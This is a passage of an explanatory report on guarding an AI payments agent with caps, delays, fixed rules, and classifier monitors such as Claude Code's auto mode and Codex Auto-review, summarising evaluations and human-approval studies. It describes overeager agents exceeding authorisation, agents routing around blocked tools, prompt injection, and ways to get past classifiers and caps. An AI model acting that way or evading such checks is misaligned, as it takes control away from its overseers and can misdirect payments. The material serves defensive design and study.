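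The rule doesn't say how high the limits should be. According to another commentary on Mondaq, SEC staff leave this to "reasonable business judgment". Firms often get it wrong. *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that set limits unreasonable for their business, exempt orders from the controls, or use separate systems without adding up the totals. Some firms also lack procedures to make sure that temporary increases in limits end. Kletz describes the same weakness in fire insulation, which workers may take off for maintenance and not put back.

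### Caps for the payments agent

The invented company first sets a cap of $50,000 per payment. Suppose 1% of its payments, or 20 a day, are larger. At five minutes each, one person can review them in less than two hours.

The daily cap is harder to choose. The company pays out $16 million on an average day and more at the end of the month, so a cap on the total would have to be very high. But it pays only about $219,000 a day to new accounts, so it can cap those payments at $400,000 a day. It also waits two days before paying any new account and uses that time to confirm the change with the supplier.

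The payment system should use its own payment history to decide which accounts are new. If it relied on the supplier file, a faulty import could make wrong accounts look established. Using its own history, it would treat them as new, and the $400,000 cap would apply.

The table shows the worst loss if such a fault misdirected every payment and every check missed it. Without limits, the agent is assumed to make its normal number of payments at the average size.

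| Time until a person stops the agent | No limits | Daily cap on new accounts | Daily cap and two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2 million | $400,000 | $0 |
| 1 day | $16 million | $400,000 | $0 |
| 4 days | $64 million | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| 10 days | $160 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |

With the cap alone, an attacker could reach $400,000 with eight payments of the largest permitted size, which would take two minutes at the normal rate of 250 payments an hour. The delay gives a person time to react. If the company will not accept a loss of more than $1 million from one event, somebody has to notice the problem within four days, so a weekly review of payments would be too slow.

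The company could make the cap harder to bypass by paying new accounts from a separate bank account. Each morning it would top the balance up to $400,000, and the bank would allow no overdraft. The limit would then hold even if the company's own software failed.

These limits would do little to prevent the agent's everyday errors. The 50 wrong payments a year to new accounts average $8,000 each and occur about once a week, so they fall far below both caps. Confirming changes during the two-day delay might catch some of them, but the company still needs other checks to catch the rest.

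### What the limits cost

Limits also stop legitimate work. If month-end payments to new accounts reach 2.4 times their average, as hourly payments do at their peak, the company would owe those accounts about $526,000 in a day. About 16 suppliers would then have to wait until the next day or until a person released their payments. Managers may be tempted to raise the cap to avoid complaints, but every increase raises the worst possible loss.

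Delaying some actions can be dangerous. An agent that stops renewing prescriptions at a daily cap could leave patients without medicine. Its operator would need staff ready to take over as soon as the agent reached the cap.

Someone who knows the limits can also stay below them. A fraudster who wants $800,000 can ask for 16 payments of $50,000, or collect ten small payments first so that the account becomes established. A monthly cap on total payments to each supplier would make this harder. The company would also have to apply each cap to the combined payments of all its agents.

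Some harm can't be undone, even if the company keeps it small. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully undoing an action: the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending someone a confidential file fails the last condition as soon as the person reads it, even if the company has a backup. In draft ratings made with AI help, they placed 115 of 536 agent tools in their least reversible class. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, and agreed with only 75 of the draft ratings. He rated nearly all the rest as less reversible than the draft had.

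Limits on disclosure therefore have to apply before the data leaves. The company can give the agent fewer records to read and a short list of places it may send data to. Waghmare and Sufi tested a related rule on recorded attacks on agents running an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They left the list empty, so every such call needed approval. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule that paused every change to data. It would have paused the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. Adding a destination to the list weakens the rule if an attacker can receive data through it, as with an email service that delivers to anyone.

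## Checking every call automatically

Caps and delays let everyday errors through. To catch these, the company has to check each payment before it goes out, and 2,000 a day is too many to check by hand, so it needs software. It can use fixed rules, which compare a few fields and always give the same result for the same input. It can also use a classifier, here a language model that reads the call and some of what led to it. A classifier can consider what somebody asked for, but it makes mistakes.

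### Fixed rules

An interlock is a fixed rule that makes an action impossible until stated conditions hold. For example, the payment system could refuse any payment that doesn't match an approved, unpaid invoice. Policy rules are more general. They allow a call, block it or send it to a person, depending on whether it matches a pattern, such as an amount above $50,000. Fixed rules are fast and cost almost nothing to run, and the wording of an invoice can't override them.

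Automatic checks fail when the important facts lie outside the fields they read. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 test runs in which its rules had raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised a recipient only in free text, which the list of approved recipients didn't reflect.

A rule can also miss harmful actions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command that removes a program's old build files and rebuilds the program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project the command deletes only the build files, and in another it also deletes the source code and its history. A rule based only on the text of the command would have to allow both or block both.

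People often write rules that allow too much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let their coding agent run any command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule permits almost anything. *ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns written instructions for agents into enforceable rules, errs toward being too strict. It interprets an instruction to use pnpm, a tool for installing software packages, as a ban on three competing tools everywhere. This causes more false alarms, but a developer can add exceptions.

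### Why instructions to the agent are not a check

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never pay an account that changed this week", may make a dangerous call less likely. But unlike a fixed rule or a classifier, it can't stop the call if the agent makes it anyway. It therefore belongs in the estimate of the demand rate, not in the list of protection layers.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file of rules on four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. Three of the agents also faced temptations, such as a destructive shortcut, with a gate in place to block forbidden requests to a simulated service. These agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. A scripting error also kept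 Dhuri from comparing behaviour with and without the file when there was no gate.

The file also had a drawback. Its instructions were to add idempotency keys and also to do exactly what the task required. OpenAI's Codex added keys that the tasks didn't call for, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Telling Claude Code "don't push" during a session gives more protection, because its classifier treats the message as a reason to block a push. But the classifier looks for the message in the transcript each time, so this protection can be lost if the software drops the message when it shortens a long conversation. In its documentation, Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

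### Which conditions belong in which check

The company should use a fixed rule when it wants no exceptions and can state the condition in terms of data it trusts. A classifier is better for conditions that depend on what a text means or what somebody asked for. The payments agent's checks might be divided like this.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| An approved, unpaid invoice exists for this supplier and amount | Fixed rule |
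| The bank confirms that the supplier owns the account | Fixed rule |
| New bank details have passed the two-day delay | Fixed rule |
| The goods on the invoice are something this supplier would plausibly sell | Classifier |
| The invoice contains text that tries to instruct the agent | Classifier |
| The payment stays within what the accounts clerk asked for | Classifier |

The fixed rules should run first, and the classifier should have no power to override them.

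A classifier needs the user's request as input. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional security testers labeled 4,897 calls by agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems, and judged that 7.7% went beyond what the client had permitted. The researchers then asked eight language models to find those calls. The median model caught 0.5% of the violations when the models had only a general policy and the call itself, but the models caught 60% to 94% when they also had the user's request.

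### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented classifier of this kind is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. A call goes through the following steps:

1. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches. The user's own rules can allow or block other calls. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Most edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records each change.
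3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the call, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the second rarely runs.

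Anthropic gives the classifier more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and disabling logs. It also tells the classifier to judge a command by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In March 2026, Anthropic ended the run at that limit if nobody was available. According to the current documentation, Claude instead keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A company whose payments agent runs unattended should probably end the run at the limit, since every further attempt is another chance to get past the classifier.

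### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

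The disadvantage is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. This would be a serious weakness for payments, because the agent looks up account numbers and the classifier would receive the number but not the supplier's record.

Trusted software can supply the missing information. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. The company's payment system could similarly fetch the supplier's record and provide it without relying on the agent.

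*Intent Contracts* (2026) instead proposes that the agent state its goal, quote the user word for word and describe the scope of the step. A small trusted model then decides what the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. The quotation shows what the user said, but the small model still has to judge whether those words cover the step.

### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls.

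| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' use of Claude Code | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, such as using a password it happened to find. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 21, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, so misses roughly tripled.

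The 17% is the most relevant result for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

The sample of data leaks is large enough to put the miss rate between about 4% and 7%. But Anthropic generated these leaks for the test, many with disguised contents, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect.

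### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test and included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

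That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. Among the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

The 7% doesn't mean that the classifier has improved on the 17% from March. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 17% came from an agent's real attempts to be helpful, and the 5.7% from generated data leaks. A classifier could easily get better at detecting theft and no better at recognising a well-meant deletion. (The 89% of planted commands that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's comparison with paid testers comes from yet another set.)

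Results on ambiguous requests were much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left the target, extent or risk of an action unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that the classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. When a command-line tool was missing, for example, the agent often edited the underlying files to get the same result. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

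Ji and colleagues say that this reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. They tested the version of the classifier available in April, and Anthropic has changed it since. But an accounts clerk may well write "sort out the overdue invoices", so the company should include such requests in its own tests.

### How many flags are real

The company can't tell from a classifier's miss and false-alarm rates alone how many of its flags will be real. That also depends on how common dangerous payments are. If *d* is the share of payments that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

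**share of flags that are real = *d*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]**

At auto mode's rates, again used only as an illustration, the company would get about eight false flags a day and one real flag every six days, so about 2% of its flags would be real.

A lower miss rate would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught every dangerous payment, only 2.4% of the payments it flagged would be dangerous. For half of flagged payments to be dangerous, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 12,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate 48 times lower than auto mode's.

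With the first stage alone, the classifier would stop 170 harmless payments a day, and about 1 in 900 flagged payments would actually be wrong. At five minutes per flag, review would take 14 hours a day. Compared with using both stages, this would prevent up to 7.6 more wrong payments a year, worth about $61,000, but require 4,900 more hours of review. That would be worthwhile only if review cost less than about $12 an hour.

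Payments to suppliers with new bank details are very different, because 1 in 200 is dangerous. With both stages, about half of the flags in this group would be real. With only the first stage, that share would fall to 5%, but the company would get only about 2.4 flags a day. It could therefore use the stricter first stage alone for this group and both stages for everything else.

| Setting | False flags a year | Real flags a year | Dangerous payments missed a year |
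|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages for all payments | 2,920 | 61 | 12.4 |
| First stage only for all payments | 62,000 | 68 | 4.8 |
| First stage only for new bank details, both stages for the rest | 3,700 | 66 | 7.2 |

The mixed setting adds about two flags a day and prevents about five more wrong payments a year, provided reviewers act on the correct flags. The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate in both groups. If fraudsters make payments to new accounts look especially convincing, the benefit will be smaller.

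Published accuracy figures have the same problem. One of the models that Caldwell and colleagues recommend caught 87% of violations, and half of its flags were correct, but 7.7% of the calls in their data were violations. Violations are much rarer among the company's payments, so if the model had the same error rates there, only about 1 flag in 800 would be correct.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. To do anything outside those limits, Codex has to request approval. Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person. In April 2026 the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

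Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The sandbox, which is a fixed limit, therefore accounted for most of the reduction in checking.

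In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers think many of the extra misses weren't serious. OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the companies used different test cases.

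The reviewer also receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, it usually gets the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. The extra information should help the reviewer work out where an account number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to instructions hidden in the tool results. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Auto-review interrupts Codex after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

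Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two systems by making 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the comparison provides little evidence about auto mode's classifier. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, because 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no reviewer.

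If Auto-review has to handle too many harmless requests, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a narrow rule for a common safe command. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach in OpenAI's own use of Codex, where a fixed network policy allows expected destinations and blocks unwanted ones, so only unfamiliar destinations need approval. The payments company could likewise let fixed rules settle the clear cases and send only the rest to its classifier.

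### Running the command before approving it

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can miss harm in the code the command starts. Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode allowed the harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this result doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

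The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no outside connections. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then gives this list to a model. If the model flags the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier within Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2% of the safe twins. In the researchers' own setup, a model that didn't see the list of effects blocked 62% of the safe twins.

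Caper can't protect a payment this way, because restoring a sandbox doesn't bring back money that has left the bank. The payment system could instead calculate what a payment would change, such as the supplier's total for the month, and give the result to the classifier. Caper also observes only one run, so an attacker could write code that behaves well in the sandbox and causes harm later.

### Delay and cost

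Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, and 6.4 seconds at the 95th percentile. Nearly all of this was the model's time; the sandbox added only about half a second to an allowed command. At 3.2 seconds each, checking the 600 payments in the company's busiest hour one at a time would take 32 minutes. Checking the operations agent's 6,000 restarts in a network failure the same way would take more than five hours.

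Caper cost $0.019 per task, which could involve several commands, while Caldwell and colleagues give prices per call. The model that caught 87% of violations cost $0.0032 a call, or about $2,300 a year for the company's 730,000 payments. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% for $0.0042 a call but flagged 19% of all calls. Reviewing eight false flags a day at five minutes each would take about 240 hours a year, and that time would almost certainly cost more than the model.

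Anthropic doesn't charge customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for auto mode's classifier. On Enterprise plans and the developer interface, separate classifier requests count towards the customer's usage and add a round trip before each action they check. Reads and most project edits skip the classifier, so the extra cost comes mainly from shell commands and network operations.

### Misread consent and shared errors

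In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

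Anthropic's current rules for consent require the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite any particular branch. Even so, a user's words carry great weight. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested.

This could be dangerous for a payments agent that runs unattended. Suppose the company's software copies each invoice into the message that starts the agent's task. A classifier that treats this message as the user's own words could mistake a fraudster's invoice for the user's consent. The company should mark invoices as outside material and give the classifier the clerk's instruction separately.

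Payment companies are also working on ways to record what a customer authorised, including Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the name because a system can only estimate what someone wanted. A record that a clerk approved a payment to an account doesn't show that the clerk knew whose account it was.

The classifier may also share the agent's errors. Auto mode's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, and if that model is unavailable, Claude Code usually uses the session's model instead. The agent and classifier may then be the same model and make the same mistake, which is a form of common-cause failure. Removing the agent's explanations keeps the agent from arguing for a mistake, but the classifier can still make the same mistake on its own.

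Both developers warn against relying on these systems alone. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The payments company can easily follow this advice for increases in the approval limit, because the agent proposes only ten a year.

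## Measuring what human approval catches when prompts are frequent

A person can carefully read ten proposed increases in an approval limit spread over a year, but most approval requests come much faster. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Designers who want to count human approval as a layer of protection need to know how often reviewers working at that pace approve actions they should reject. One large experiment has measured this for people reviewing an AI agent's actions.

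### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

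The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

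| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row matters most to a company that wants a person to back up a classifier. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, testers caught six, or about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%). They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. At a 5% catch rate, a person who reviewed every payment the classifier passed would reduce the invented company's wrong payments only from 12.4 to 11.8 a year.

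### Weaknesses of the experiment

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, which makes it hard for others to judge how obvious they were. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that such people are uncommon.

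The testers were also paid to work in a test environment, and a developer whose own database is at risk would presumably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more alert than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a plausible mistake. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, so the true figure for developers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

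More fundamentally, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught the dangerous command every time. The classifier probably didn't get its 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since it stopped only 0.4% of harmless calls in the March evaluation. But a fair comparison would report missed dangerous commands and false alarms for both the testers and the classifier on the same sessions.

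Fatigue may not explain the entire fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group or explain how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous prompt. If testers who click without reading get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. Other research still gives reason to expect a decline, but its size is uncertain.

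The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands in the test. On SABER, another set of tasks, Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% of tasks ended in harm when auto mode's classifier handled approvals, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all, so the classifier prevented only about a quarter of the harm. A different set of commands could change the human result just as much.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but not of its findings about people.

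### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%, which it takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

When most prompts are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. In the payments example, 1 in 10,000 proposed payments is dangerous, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse 60 payments a day, although the agent proposes a dangerous one only every five days. Claude Code users' 97% approval rate would show carelessness only if they should have refused more than 3% of prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report what share they should have refused. The rise from 93% isn't good evidence of growing fatigue either, since the model and its users both changed in those months.

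Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they are willing to refuse. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to run one routine command. The difference is consistent with inattention to permission prompts but doesn't show how common that inattention is.

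Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips all permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

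A person can't stop a command they never see, so the miss rate should also count dangerous commands in the quarter of sessions that start without prompts. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, as the testers did, and these commands were spread evenly over all sessions, people would catch about 10% overall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, these counts don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

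### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the two modes in real use by analysing sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

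This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned sessions to the two modes. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes infrastructure. If so, more harm would occur in manual sessions even if people were the better reviewers.

The flagging can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although both modes are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode, flagged or not.

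### Other studies of people who supervise agents

The closest independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better detection. Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

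This was probably easier than the testers' job because more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, each prompt described the action in plain language, and the participants had nothing else to do. Some of the approvals may not have been errors. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's results therefore reflect both inattention and disagreement about what an assistant should do.

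Fewer prompts didn't improve detection. In another group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left the remaining ten actions for participants to review. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The cut from 18 prompts to ten may be too small to matter, since 18 is already far below the number at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of change over months. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

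Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, as they may well have after updates in 2025, reviewers would have been right to approve more. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found behavioural signs of habituation in code review, with approvals rising steadily rather than in sudden jumps, but found no matching decline in the language of the reviews.

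People who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show how many dangerous actions they missed.

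Reviewers who pay attention can still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests, inspected an agent's output and believed they had checked enough, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Similarly, a reviewer at the payments company could spend ten minutes on an invoice and still approve it, because nothing on the invoice shows that the bank account belongs to someone else.

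### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents, mainly because of airport baggage screening. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in *Nature* in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

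Some of these errors may be slips of the hand. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, though Wolfe's group then found that it persisted in a more realistic baggage task. The effect also occurs in experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of cancers when researchers mixed the test cases into ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

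Agent approval resembles these tasks in that the targets are rare. Dangerous payments are a hundred times rarer than the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition, so the effect could be stronger, although nobody can safely extend the curve that far. But a screener has to find an object hidden in a picture, whereas a dangerous command is in plain view of anyone who reads and understands it. Rarity also can't explain all of the testers' misses, because volunteers still found 70% of the tools at 1% prevalence, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the commands. Many testers probably didn't read the prompt or didn't recognise what the command would do.

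### How false alarms reduce responses

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore an alarm that has often been false. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had volunteers work on a task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. Most volunteers responded to about the same share of alarms as were real. If a reviewer at the payments company responded the same way, they would investigate about 2% of the payments that the classifier stopped. If they couldn't tell which payments were dangerous, they would catch about one of the 61 dangerous payments in the queue each year.

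This probably overstates the danger for professionals with good information. Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half of the collision alerts at American air traffic control centres were false, but that controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond. Controllers can look at the radar and judge for themselves whether two aircraft are too close. A payments clerk can judge a payment independently only if the evidence about the bank account is easy to reach.

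The comparison suits a queue of flagged payments much better than a coding agent's ordinary prompts. Payments are flagged because something may be wrong, and reviewers learn that usually nothing is. An agent that asks for approval before every command does so whether or not anything seems wrong. Reviewing those prompts is more like routine inspection, so research on people who monitor reliable machines is a better guide.

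### Complacency towards reliable automation

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that research in *Human Factors* in 2010. They use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of automation, and conclude that it occurs mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh shows how the effect works. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they were also supposed to notice any faults the system missed. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

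The volunteers' situation closely resembles that of a developer who is thinking about a design problem when a prompt arrives from a coding agent that has been right all morning. The prompt and the design problem compete for the developer's attention. But the simulated system failed far more often than a good payment agent would, which gave the volunteers more reminders to keep watching. A reviewer who only checks payments also has fewer distractions, so complacency might be weaker there and the low-prevalence effect relatively more important.

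### Drug alerts and browser warnings

Hospital prescribing software frequently warns doctors about risks of serious harm, such as allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

Many of those overrides were correct. In a 2014 study of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 53% of them. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides and found about half appropriate. An override rate has the same weakness as Claude Code's approval rate, because it combines sensible decisions with careless ones.

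The number of prompts seems to affect how people respond to them. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. They found no sign, however, that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. Repeated uninformative alerts may therefore reduce responsiveness more than the passage of time does.

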